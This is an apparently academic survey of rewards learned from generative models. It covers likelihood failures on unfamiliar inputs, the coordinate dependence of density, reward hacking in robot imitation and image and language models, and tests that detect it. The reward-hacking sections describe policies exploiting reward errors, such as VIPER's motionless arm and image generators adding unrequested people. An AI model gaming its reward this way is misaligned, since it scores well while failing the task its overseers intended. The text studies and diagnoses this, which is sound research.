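Newer generative models produce much better images, but recent work finds that they have the same weakness. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) computed likelihoods for a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and found that it also gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirmed the bias towards simple inputs for rectified flow, a form of flow matching.

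In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) compared many scores on 12 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image collections. The table gives the probability that a score ranks a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random image from the model's own distribution. Guessing would give 0.5. Reconstruction error measures how well a diffusion model recovers an image after noise is added, so it is closely related to the denoising loss. Their method, also called DUO, combines this error with a measure of how strongly the network's internal features react to small changes in the input.

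| Score | Average of 12 pairs | House numbers, model of CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, model of CIFAR-100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.584 | 0.545 | 0.480 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.817 | 0.944 | 0.462 |
| DUO | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.657 |

Reconstruction error did much better than likelihood on average, but it did slightly worse than guessing on the last pair, where both collections contain photographs of everyday objects. Likelihood did a little better than guessing in the house-number test, whereas Ding and colleagues found clearly higher likelihoods for the wrong images. The severity of the problem therefore seems to depend on the model and how the likelihood is computed.

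Javid and colleagues also proved that a perfect denoiser can have a lower average error on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. The difference in average error is a penalty for the mismatch between the two distributions, which is never negative, plus the difference in how hard the two kinds of input are to denoise. The error is lower on unfamiliar inputs when they are easier to denoise by more than the penalty.

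A one-dimensional version of their example shows how this could affect the arm. Suppose the operator always passes an obstacle exactly 1 cm to the left or 1 cm to the right, equally often. With noise of standard deviation 2 cm, a noisy position often gives little indication of which side it came from, so the denoiser's estimate is near the middle. Its average squared error is 0.80 for the demonstrated positions and only 0.17 for the position in between, where the arm would hit the obstacle. With noise of 0.5 cm, the errors are 0.07 and 0.63, so the ranking is correct. Energies have this problem too, because at the wider noise level the noisy data are about 10 per cent denser in the middle than at either demonstrated position. NEAR uses wide noise to guide an untrained policy, so it can send the policy to the wrong place.

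Changing the score or its input can help. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports significant gains from applying the typicality test to a diffusion model's likelihood bound, even one image at a time. Ding and colleagues still used the likelihood, but trained the diffusion model on features that a pretrained network extracted from each image. The average ranking accuracy over four unfamiliar collections was 93 per cent with the best of three self-supervised networks and 64 per cent with the worst. Success therefore depends on whether the features separate the inputs the way the user wants.

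Most of this evidence comes from images. Joint angles and motor commands have far fewer dimensions than images and no background texture, so the size of the effect may differ. But the entropy formula applies to any kind of data.

### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

The success of changing the input suggests a more basic problem with density itself. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even an exact density doesn't show which inputs are unusual, because the density depends on the representation chosen for the inputs.

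Suppose the peg's distance from the hole, x, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in the demonstrations, so every distance has a density of 1. If the software records the squared distance, y = x², the density becomes

p(y) = 1 / (2√y)

The density is 5 at y = 0.01 and 0.56 at y = 0.81. These values correspond to distances of 0.1 and 0.9, which were equally common. The operator's behaviour hasn't changed, and y contains the same information as x, but a log-density reward that was equal at both distances is now 2.2 higher at the shorter one.

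This happens because squaring compresses some intervals more than others. Distances from 0.09 to 0.11 and from 0.89 to 0.91 each have a probability of 0.02. After squaring, the first interval is 0.004 wide and the second is 0.036 wide, so the density is nine times higher in the first. A nonlinear change such as squaring shifts log-densities by different amounts and can reverse their order, whereas converting radians to degrees shifts them all by the same amount.

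Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any density that is positive everywhere, and any continuous score that stays above some positive value, an invertible change of coordinates can make the density equal the score at every point. The change only has to alter one coordinate. Another change makes the density uniform, so the typicality test accepts everything. Even knowing the overall distribution in the new coordinates doesn't help, because some changes preserve that distribution while swapping the densities of a normal point and an unusual one.

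Simulator designers choose between positions and joint angles, and between speeds and their logarithms, for reasons unrelated to the reward, yet these choices can change the learned reward. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that density-based methods need explicit assumptions about which representation suits the task. The dependence on coordinates can also be useful, since coordinates that stretch out the last millimetre above the hole would make the reward more sensitive to small differences there.

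Density ratios avoid the problem because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. An ideal log-ratio reward is therefore the same in x and y, though a network trained on limited data may still learn it more easily in one than the other. The full KL objective is also unaffected, because its entropy term cancels the change in the average log-density. The coordinates affect which behaviour is best only when a method drops that term.

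VIPER's video codes are discrete, so they have probabilities instead of densities, and renaming the codes does not change those probabilities. The choice of codebook still affects them. If the encoder gives five different codes to slightly different views of the peg and one code to every view of an empty gripper, the peg's probability is split among five codes.

### Scoring the next step after an unfamiliar history

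Some models, such as VIPER and action likelihoods, score each step given what came before. Their scores can be unreliable even if the next step looks ordinary, because the history may be unlike anything in the demonstrations. The ratio in the density-ratio bound then compares histories and next steps together, so a single history that the expert never produced makes C infinite.

Conditional probabilities also have to add up to one after every history, including strange ones. If the arm is folded behind its base and the model spreads its probability evenly over ten possible commands, each has a log-probability of −2.3. If the model wrongly puts nearly all of it on one command, that command scores almost zero, the best score possible. A joint density of states and actions could penalise the state itself, whereas a conditional model scores only what comes next.

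In the earlier example of a slipping peg, the slip lowers the reward by 24.8 compared with a typical frame of the operator's movement. If the arm then stops, and the model finds the motionless scene as predictable as any other still image, each new frame scores 11 more than a frame of the operator's movement. After three still frames, the failed run has a higher total than the operator's would have had. No demonstration contains a dropped peg, so the model may not generalise this way, but nothing in its training prevents it.

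On the tabletop tasks, Escontrela and colleagues found that their video model gave high likelihoods to stationary runs, and the resulting policies rarely moved. They suggest this was partly because the demonstrations started slowly and consecutive frames were nearly identical. Using only every fourth frame in both training and scoring helped. However, VIPER gave consistently low rewards to random movements, and its total reward rose with the true return across 40 runs. Random movement is easy to recognise as unlike the expert, so the low rewards are weaker evidence about how VIPER scores behaviour that is smooth, predictable and wrong.

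The clearest example of an unfamiliar history comes from the Atari game Pong. The opponent's score stayed at zero in all the expert videos. An agent that is still learning soon loses a point, and every frame for the rest of the game then shows a score that was not in the video model's training data. Even if the ball and paddles move just as they do in the expert videos, the changed digit puts the whole image outside the expert data.

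Escontrela and colleagues observed that the agent tended to behave more erratically once the opponent had scored. When they masked the scoreboard while training the video model, the learned policies were generally more stable, and performance improved across their Atari games. They attribute the difference to noisier rewards after an unfamiliar score. The published comparison for Pong measures how well the agents played, not how the reward changed between frames that differed only in the score, so it doesn't show whether the unfamiliar digits made the reward too high or too low.

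Masking the scoreboard removes a difference between the agent's images and the expert's that has little to do with how to play. A rally at 0–1 can then look the same as one at 0–0, so the demonstrations cover it again. But someone has to know which part of the image to hide. In a video of the peg task, that might be a clock on the wall or the operator's sleeve, and masking too much could also hide the hole.

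## How reinforcement learning exploits errors in the reward

An error in the learned reward does little harm if it affects only states the policy never visits. But reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, including behaviour that scores highly only because the reward is wrong. Reward exploitation occurs when the policy uses these errors to increase its learned reward while its performance on the intended task stalls or falls. This can happen even if the errors average zero across all possible behaviours.

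### How selection turns random error into bias

Suppose the arm can choose among N ways of approaching the hole, all equally good. The learned score of each is its true value plus a Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the arm picks the approach with the highest score. For any positive number t,

exp(t · E[largest error]) ≤ E[exp(t · largest error)] ≤ N exp(t²σ²/2)

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest of the N terms with their sum. Taking logs and choosing the t that gives the tightest bound, √(2 ln N)/σ, leaves

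E[largest error] ≤ σ √(2 ln N)

| Number of candidates | Upper bound | Actual value for independent errors |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2.1σ | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.7σ | 3.2σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3σ | 4.9σ |

The average error over all the candidates is still about zero, so a test on randomly chosen approaches would show no bias.

Here the arm loses nothing by choosing on error alone, because all the approaches are equally good. Choosing this way can lead to worse behaviour if that behaviour also has larger errors, which is likely outside the expert data. Suppose familiar approaches have a true value of 10 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, while strange ones have a true value of 8 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. With ten candidates of each kind, the highest-scoring familiar approach averages 10.15 and the highest-scoring strange one 9.54, so the arm usually picks a familiar one.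 With a thousand of each, the averages are 10.32 and 11.24, so the more thorough search usually picks a strange one, which raises the learned score but lowers the true value from 10 to 8.

The upper bound holds even if the errors are correlated, but the expected largest error can then be much smaller than the bound. A neural network makes similar errors on similar movements, so a million slight variations on one approach may be equivalent to only a few independent candidates. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.9, the expected largest error among a million candidates would be 1.5σ, compared with 4.9σ for independent errors.

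Errors at different steps of a run are also correlated, which makes exploitation worse. A frozen reward makes the same error every time the arm returns to a position, so an arm that stands still for 200 steps where the error is +0.1 collects 20 in extra reward. If each step brought a new, independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the errors would typically add up to only about 1.4.

Each reinforcement learning update also moves the policy towards higher scores, so the policy can climb to a false peak that random search would almost never find. The peak in the earlier 20-dimensional example occupied 10⁻²⁰ of the volume, but an agent could still reach it if the reward sloped up towards it from the expert data.

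An error that changes each time the method computes the reward is less dangerous than one that stays the same, because no behaviour can reliably gain reward from it. DIFO, the method in *Diffusion Imitation from Observation*, scores each transition with a single random noise level. The standard deviation of repeated scores was 32 per cent of their mean early in training and 14 per cent by the end. Averaging over more noise levels made little difference to performance on the two tasks tested.

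### When two rewards are hackable

Researchers often call reward exploitation reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it a formal definition. A pair of reward functions is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, the rewards rank the two policies in opposite orders.

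Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the learned reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the true and learned rewards are unhackable, because whenever one set of rooms has a higher learned reward than another, its true reward is at least as high. If the learned reward counts only the attic, they are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone has a higher learned reward than cleaning the other two rooms but a lower true reward.

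These robots either clean a room or don't, so there are only eight policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set contains every small variation of some policy, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all the policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same return. Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, so unless one return is constant or both increase in the same direction, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that restricting the set to nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid this.

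A reward from a generative model will almost never rank every policy exactly as the task's true reward does, so it is hackable in this sense, as are most rewards a programmer might write. A reward counts as hackable even if the disagreement is tiny and reinforcement learning would never reach the policies involved. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions and two fixed rewards, so it applies to a saved copy of a log-ratio reward but not to the process of retraining it.

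Skalse and colleagues suggest that rewards from inverse reinforcement learning may be better as aids to learning a policy than as specifications to optimise. They add that their strict definition weakens this conclusion.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The learned reward must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy. It is hackable if the policy with the highest learned return has a lower true return than the reference policy. For the arm, a natural reference is the policy from behavioural cloning. If the clone inserts the peg in 60 per cent of attempts and the policy with the highest learned return does so in 40 per cent, the reward is hackable. However, an experiment can only test the policy that training found, which may not have the highest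 learned return.

#### Imperfect world models

A world model predicts how the environment responds to actions, and an agent can plan or practise inside it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation of such a model in the same way as reward hacking. A world model is exploitable if it and the real environment rank two policies in opposite orders under the same task reward. The paper proves that whenever a world model is exploitable, there is a second reward that forms a hackable pair with the task reward in the real environment.

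The proof constructs this second reward from two policies, π and π′, where π is really better but the model ranks π′ higher. The reward for each state-action pair is the discounted number of visits by π′ minus the discounted number by π, which always favours π′. The converse does not hold. For example, a reward for pressing the left button conflicts with a reward for pressing the right one, but no error about how the environment responds can change the return from pressing either button.

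The second reward in the proof comes from the visits of two policies. The same construction works for any two policies that differ in true return, even without a world model, so the result doesn't show that VIPER's reward is hackable because its video model is imperfect. VIPER's agent also practises in the real simulator and uses the video model only for scoring.

If the learned reward is within e of the true reward at every state-action pair, and the two rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, then the policies' expected returns differ by at most e/(1 − γ) under at least one of the rewards. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, that limit is 1. Errors in a world model can do more damage because they also change which states come later. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a rough limit that grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ). For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, it is 10,000 times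 the largest error in the transition probabilities. The limit for rewards depends on the largest error at any state-action pair, which training on the fifty recordings doesn't control.

### Cases with generative rewards

The best-known case is VIPER's motionless robot arm. A simple example shows why it helped to train and score the model on every fourth frame. Suppose the operator's arm crosses into a new patch of the image every third frame, and the model predicts each frame from only the previous one. The arm stays in the same patch two-thirds of the time, so an exact model gives a still frame a log-probability of −0.41 and a moving frame −1.10. An arm that never moves therefore scores −0.41 per frame, higher than the operator's average of −0.64. If the model uses only every fourth frame, the operator's arm has moved every time, so a still frame becomes very improbable.

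The model in this example makes no mistakes. The still arm gets the highest reward because the reward has no entropy term and the model has a short memory, so more training data wouldn't help. In the real experiment, Escontrela and colleagues don't separate these causes from errors in the video model.

Two other experiments support the same explanation. In the first, the agents' behaviour collapsed without an exploration bonus, and increasing the bonus improved performance. The second used BYOL, a model that predicts a compact summary of future frames, and rewarded agents when its predictions were accurate. These agents often ended up in a stationary pose that earned a high reward. A high learned reward for failed behaviour is stronger evidence of exploitation than poor performance alone.

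By contrast, the model itself was at fault when Kim and colleagues' four-legged robot settled on false peaks in the learned density.

#### DIFO's frozen diffusion model

*Diffusion Imitation from Observation* argues that a policy can exploit a frozen diffusion model by finding states that have a low denoising loss but are very different from the expert's. To support this, the paper compares its own method, DIFO, with a frozen version on eight tasks, using five random seeds for each. The frozen version trains a diffusion model to predict the expert's next state from the current one, then uses the negative denoising loss as the reward. DIFO keeps training the model to separate expert transitions from the agent's.

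The frozen version learned poorly on most tasks, except for one in which a robot arm closes a drawer. DIFO matched or beat the best competing method on all eight tasks. The paper shows this comparison only as learning curves, so it gives no exact figure for the gap. In a separate maze test with a four-legged robot, DIFO's success rate was about 80 per cent with 200 demonstrations, 70 per cent with 50 and 20 per cent with 25, but this test did not compare frozen and unfrozen rewards.

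The two versions also differ in more than retraining. The frozen model had four layers of 512 units, while DIFO's had three layers of 256, and they calculated the reward differently. The reward's sign can't explain most of the results, because episodes had a fixed length on every task except car racing.

A second experiment removed the classification loss from DIFO and left only ordinary diffusion training on expert data. The agent failed to learn either task tested. However, DIFO's reward compares the losses under an "expert" and an "agent" label, and without the classification loss, nothing trains the network's output for the "agent" label. The agent could therefore have failed because the loss under that label was arbitrary, rather than because it exploited errors in the reward.

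Together, the experiments show that training on the agent's behaviour helped DIFO, but not that the frozen policies earned high rewards in strange states. Establishing that would require comparing the states those policies visited, and the denoising losses on those states, with the expert's.

Other frozen rewards have worked reasonably well. The energies of Diwan and colleagues performed comparably to a retrained discriminator on several motions, and Mo and colleagues still built their 2026 humanoid method on SMP's frozen denoising loss. SMP's agents also receive a task reward, so an agent that exploits the loss without doing the task misses part of the total reward. How easily an agent can exploit a frozen reward therefore depends on the method and the task.

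#### Retrained rewards and image generators

Retraining doesn't rule out errors in the reward. *Probability Density Estimation Based Imitation Learning* (2021) describes how dividing an estimate of the expert's density by an estimate of the agent's can produce a misleading reward. Suppose the arm enters a position it has rarely visited, where the estimates are 0.001 for the expert and 0.00001 for the agent. The ratio is 100, even if both numbers are little more than estimation error. The reward should fall once the agent's estimate includes the new visits, but until then it encourages the arm to go there.

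Wan and colleagues warn that a discriminator built from a flow-matching model can overfit the expert data and give misleading rewards in unfamiliar states. They give this as the reason for FM-IRL's penalty, which keeps the policy near the expert's actions.

*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) shows the whole pattern more clearly, in image generation. It trained an image generator with a reward model that was built on a diffusion model and learned from human preferences, not demonstrations. Early in training, the reward rose together with PickScore, a separate measure of image quality. Later, PickScore levelled off or fell, while the reward fluctuated or reached a plateau. The generator had started adding people the prompt didn't mention and drifting towards an anime style. PickScore is also a learned model and can be wrong, but the unrequested people are visible in the images.

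The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes such failures partly to the reward model staying fixed while the generator keeps changing. Over time, the generator can come to exploit quirks in the scoring.

### Other failures that look similar

An arm can fail to insert the peg without exploiting an error in the reward. A useful first check is to score the operator's runs and the arm's failed runs with the same saved reward. If the operator's runs score much higher, the reward ranks the two correctly and the arm hasn't found the better behaviour. If the arm's failed runs score higher, the reward ranks the two incorrectly.

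| Cause | Learned return of the agent | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | At least as high as the expert's | Inspect the highest-scoring runs |
| Poor exploration | Lower than the expert's | Start some episodes from demonstrated states |
| Badly chosen offset | Depends on episode length | Fix the length and train again |
| Unstable learner | Rises and falls during training | Repeat with the same reward and other seeds |

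Starting episodes from demonstrated states helps identify poor exploration. If the arm learns to finish the insertion when the peg is already above the hole, the reward there is adequate, and the difficulty was reaching that point. An offset that favours short or long episodes is a fault in the reward, but it can mislead the agent even when the model scores every step correctly.

Training is often unstable when the reward is retrained. Diwan and colleagues show an adversarial policy that learned to walk in the required style and then got worse after about 16 million training samples. They attribute the decline to the discriminator, which keeps changing and can saturate. This differs from exploiting an error in the reward, because the policy has lost its guidance rather than found a behaviour that scores higher than it should.

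The learner can also be too slow. *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) trained a large model, the student, to turn camera images and instructions into robot commands. A discriminator compared the student's joint positions with a fixed set from a better-trained teacher. The student had to put an object on a plate and initially succeeded in 26.2 per cent of tests. Its success rate was unchanged after training with a learning rate of 0.000002, but reached 68.8 per cent with a rate of 0.00005 and the same discriminator design. Direct scores from the teacher raised success to only 28.1 per cent at the lower rate, so the learned reward was probably not the main obstacle. The runs also differed in length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the learning rate.

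### Tests for exploitation

#### Plotting learned reward against true return

The most direct test for this exploitation is to save the policy at regular intervals and plot its return under the learned reward against its return under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which both returns rise at first, then the true return suddenly collapses while the return under the imperfect reward keeps rising. They cite Pan and colleagues, who wrote imperfect rewards by hand and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

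A single correlation can hide this pattern. If five successive policies have learned returns of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 and true returns of 0, 300, 500, 480 and 450, the correlation is 0.82, even though the true return falls after the third policy while the learned return keeps rising. The points also need to come from policies trained on the learned reward, because expert and random runs may lie close to a line but don't include the behaviour that optimisation would find.

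This test requires a measure of success. On a real arm, someone can count completed insertions for a few of the saved policies.

#### Scoring with a separately trained model

A second reward model, trained from different random starting weights and preferably on different demonstrations, can be used to detect errors that only the first model makes. In the selection example with a million candidates, the first model's expected error on the chosen approach is 4.9σ. If the second model's errors are independent, its expected error on that approach is zero, and the expected gap of 4.9σ between the two scores makes the exploitation detectable. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second model's expected error is 3.9σ, and the expected gap is only about 1σ.

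Agreement between similar models is therefore weak evidence that a reward is correct. When Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods from five flows, the average was still higher for the wrong images. A second copy of VIPER might also reward the motionless arm. A different type of model, or one also trained on labelled failures, would be a stronger test.

#### Comparing the states visited

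A researcher can compare the agent's states with the expert's without a true return, by measuring distances to the nearest demonstrations, training a classifier to separate the two sets, or comparing simple quantities such as speed. A high learned reward in states far from every demonstration would support DIFO's explanation, but it wouldn't prove that the behaviour was bad, because the arm might have found a new route that works.

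The result also depends on which features the comparison includes. Zhu and Wang's discriminator received eight joint positions but no information about the object. An arm could match the teacher's joint positions perfectly with an empty gripper, so a comparison based on the same features would not detect the failure.

Success also needs to be defined carefully. In one of Zhu and Wang's test runs, the student put the object on the plate, then picked it up again. The run counted as a success if the object only had to be on the plate at some point, but not if it had to be there at the end. The student with the higher learning rate scored 68.8 per cent on the first measure and 46.5 per cent on the second. The gap was almost the same for the student trained on the teacher's direct scores, so the discriminator's missing information may not be the cause.

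#### Training a new policy on the saved reward

A researcher can check whether a failure comes from the reward or from policy training by freezing the reward and training several new policies on it from scratch. If they all end up motionless beside the hole with high returns under the learned reward, the reward is at fault. If one fails and the others insert the peg, poor exploration or unstable training is a better explanation.

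Training a new policy on the saved reward is a demanding test for a retrained reward. Its discriminator has learned to reject the mistakes of one series of policies, and a new policy may make different ones. A new policy can also fail because the saved reward is flat, as it is after a perfect match with the expert. The new policy's return under the learned reward shows which failure occurred. A policy that exploits the reward scores at least as well as the expert, while a flat reward gives nearly the same score to everything.

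#### Training on random noise

Zhu and Wang also replaced the discriminator's output with random noise, which contains no information about the teacher or the task. The student's success rate still peaked at 42 per cent during training, compared with 26.2 per cent for the starting model in standalone tests. With a learned reward, the same peak could easily have been mistaken for partial success.

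The two percentages measure different things. In the standalone tests, the student always chose its most probable action on a fixed set of 256 attempts, while during training it sampled its actions at random. Zhu and Wang didn't run a standalone test on the noise-trained student, so we don't know whether that student had improved.

Picking the highest point of a noisy curve is another instance of the selection effect. If each point averages 256 attempts and the true success rate stays at 26.2 per cent, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points. The expected maximum of 150 such points is then at most about 35 per cent, so this noise is probably too small to explain a peak of 42 per cent. Random updates may have temporarily improved the student's behaviour, or sampling its actions may have given a higher success rate than always choosing the most probable one.

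Their learned reward also produced large swings in success rate. Between steps 150 and 300 of the run with the higher learning rate, success during training ranged from 41.8 to 77.0 per cent, while standalone tests gave 68.8 per cent at step 150 and 66.4 per cent at step 280. From step 150 onwards, another run made four passes over each batch of experience instead of one. It reached 76.6 per cent in the standalone test, although its training curve largely overlapped with the first run's.

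Zhu and Wang point out that the noise experiment doesn't show that learned rewards are irrelevant. Measuring how much a learned reward contributes would require giving the student trained on noise and the student trained on the learned reward the same learning rate, amount of practice and standalone tests, choosing the checkpoint in advance, and running several random seeds for each reward.

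## Rewards from demonstrations for language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and a demonstration is an expert's answer. Supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to train on such answers, is behavioural cloning, since it raises the probability of each expert token given the text before it.

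Three things are easier here than with a robot arm:

- **The transitions are known.** Adding a token to the text gives the next state, so there is no luck in the outcome and no need for a simulator.
- **The starting model is strong.** It already writes fluent text, whereas an untrained arm moves at random.
- **Token likelihoods are exact.** One pass through the network gives the probability of every token in an answer. Tokens are discrete, so these are real probabilities and don't depend on units.

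The last advantage disappears when a model reasons before it answers. The probability of the answer is then a sum over every reasoning text that could have led to it, and *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes this sum as impractical to compute.

Errors can still compound, because the model trains on expert text but has to continue its own text when it generates. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) cites Braverman and colleagues' 2019 finding that models become less certain of the next token as their own text gets longer. A perfect model's average uncertainty would stay level.

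### Reading a reward from the logits

Before each token, the network outputs a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the tokens' probabilities. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that the logits already contain a reward, so there is no need to train a separate one.

Their derivation starts from a method that infers action values Q from recorded data alone. It maximises, over the expert's tokens, the sum of

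Q(s, a) − α log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/α)

where b runs over the vocabulary and α is the randomness weight, written λ earlier. This expression is α times the log-probability of token *a* under a model whose logits are Q/α. Maximising it is therefore the same as training the model to predict the next token, and a trained model's logits, scaled by α, are a solution. Subtracting the value of the next state gives the reward:

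r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

This reward is the action log-likelihood plus a shaping term. If V is zero after the last token, the shaping terms cancel over a complete answer except for V(prompt), so the total reward ranks answers to the same prompt by their likelihood.

The logits don't determine the reward for each token. Adding 5 to every logit in one state in the middle of an answer leaves the probabilities unchanged, but raises the reward for leaving that state by 5α and lowers the reward for entering it by 5α. *Generalist Reward Models* acknowledges this ambiguity. *LC-ERD* (2026) nevertheless equates the logits with the optimal action values and claims to recover the reward directly. It argues that the two training problems have the same solutions, but both problems have infinitely many solutions.

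*Generalist Reward Models* bounds the error in comparisons between answers rather than the error in the reward. Suppose the expert follows the maximum-entropy model, and the learned log-probability of any token is wrong by at most ε. For two answers of H tokens, the predicted probability that one is preferable to the other is then wrong by at most αHε/2. With α = 1, ε = 0.01 and 500 tokens, this bound is 2.5, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would require ε = 0.0004. The token error must also stay within ε after every possible text, including texts unlike anything in the training data.

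The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the derivation treats the training data as near-optimal expert demonstrations. This assumption is reasonable for carefully written answers but much less so for the web text used in pretraining, where a popular misconception can be more likely than the correct answer and so receive a higher reward.

Li, Xu and colleagues report that their reward outperformed language models prompted to act as judges, and could outperform reward models trained on human preferences. They also prove that reinforcement learning with this reward improves a bound on the model's shortfall from quadratic to linear in the answer's length. However, the results of Foster and colleagues show that cloning itself can do better than the quadratic bound.

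The effect of rewarding a model with its own likelihood depends on the rest of the objective. With an entropy bonus of weight α, the best policy is the original model. With a penalty of the same weight for moving away from that model, the best policy squares the original probabilities and rescales them, so two answers with probabilities of 75 and 25 per cent would end up at 90 and 10 per cent. This helps if the model's most probable answers are better than its average ones. Jelassi and colleagues caution that such rewards reinforce what is already probable, without necessarily covering more of the expert's behaviour.

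The formula also covers a common kind of automatic judge, which prompts a model with the question of whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This reward depends on the model's assessment of the answer, not on how predictable the answer's wording is.

### Why likely text can be short or repetitive

A token's log-probability is never positive, so every extra token lowers an answer's log-likelihood or leaves it unchanged. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason that maximising log-likelihood favours short answers. A vague answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a log-likelihood of −13.9. A careful answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a lower log-likelihood, −21.1, even though each of its tokens is more predictable.

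Averaging the log-probability over the tokens removes this penalty but can reward repetition. Suppose the model writes the 20-token answer and then repeats it nine times, with a probability of 0.99 for each repeated token. The average log-probability rises from −0.69 to −0.08. As with the biased coin, the most probable sequence can lack the variety of ordinary text.

Repetition can appear even when nobody maximises the likelihood. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 25,000 stories people posted on Reddit. The fine-tuned model's stories lost coherence and got stuck in redundant loops. In a judge model's comparisons with human stories, they won less often than the original model's stories did. Damani and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors. They didn't measure how often the loops occurred, so the result doesn't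 show how much of the problem comes from the likelihood itself.

*Beyond Imitation* corrects the bias towards short answers by comparing two stages of fine-tuning:

r(s, a) = log π_final(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

Here π_half is the model saved halfway through training. This reward is positive for tokens that became more likely in the second half, so longer answers no longer automatically score lower. It also discards whatever the model had learned by the halfway point. If the halfway and final models both give a correct step a probability of 0.9, the reward for that step is zero.

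The paper gives an example of an overtime calculation in which someone has changed the correct multiplier, 1.2, to 2.2. The reward drops at the wrong digit and changes little at most other tokens. The paper reports that training on this reward raised four base models' scores on four instruction-following tests above what fine-tuning achieved. The guaranteed improvement is the gain in learned reward minus 2H times the largest reward error, where H is the number of tokens. With 500 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the learned reward would have to rise by more than 10 before any improvement was guaranteed.

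### Rewarding reasoning by the likelihood of a reference answer

Some recent methods score the expert's answer instead of the model's. The model reads question q and writes some reasoning z, and its reward is the log-probability it would then give to the reference answer a*:

r(z) = log π(a* | q, z)

Reasoning gets a higher reward when it makes the expert's answer easier to predict. This doesn't require checking answers or having the expert's reasoning. A variant uses negative perplexity, which depends on the average log-probability per token and so doesn't penalise questions with long answers.

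Cai and colleagues tested both versions as baselines for their own method, RARO, and reported the better one for each task. The table compares them with fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning from a verifier, a program that checks the answers. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath contains general mathematics problems. The poetry row shows how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

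| Task and model size | Starting model | Fine-tuning | Reference likelihood | RARO | Verifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0% | 40.7% | 2.2% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion parameters | 44.2% | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion parameters | 1.2% | 5.9% | 3.9% | 25.0% | None |

Reference likelihood helped with mathematics but hardly at all with Countdown. Cai and colleagues suspect that the starting model was too weak to produce useful reasoning or informative probabilities. Another possible reason is that Countdown problems can have several solutions. If the reference is 8 × 3 × 1 × 1, reasoning that leads to 8 × 3 ÷ 1 ÷ 1 is equally correct but may make the reference less likely. This problem is much worse for poetry, because even excellent planning for a poem does little to predict the expert's exact words.

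These results come from a paper that proposes a competing method. Cai and colleagues matched the data and training budgets where possible, but the developers of reference-likelihood methods might have tuned them better.

### Comparing the model's answers with the expert's

Other methods learn to distinguish the model's answers from the expert's. They differ in what they compare and in whether the reward changes during training.

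In RARO, a critic compares the expert's and the model's answers to the same question and picks the one it judges to be the expert's, or declares a tie. The model receives a full reward if the critic picks its answer and a smaller one for a tie. The same network serves as model and critic, and training continuously improves it in both roles. Judging single answers instead of pairs reduced the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3 to 36.9 per cent. Removing the store of old answers, which keeps the critic from forgetting earlier mistakes, reduced accuracy to 35.4 per cent.

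Inverse-RLignment (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) keeps its reward frozen. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal explain in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) that it trains a classifier to distinguish a fine-tuned model's samples from the original model's. Because both sets of samples come from models, the classifier is less likely to simply detect who wrote the text. Sun and van der Schaar used the classifier's score to choose the best of several answers, but didn't alternate between training the model and training the classifier.

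**VARL**, the method of Damani and colleagues, adds a retrained discriminator to a verifier. The reward is the discriminator's output D if the answer passes the verifier and zero otherwise. Using log D instead would favor incorrect answers, because they would get zero while correct ones would get a negative reward.

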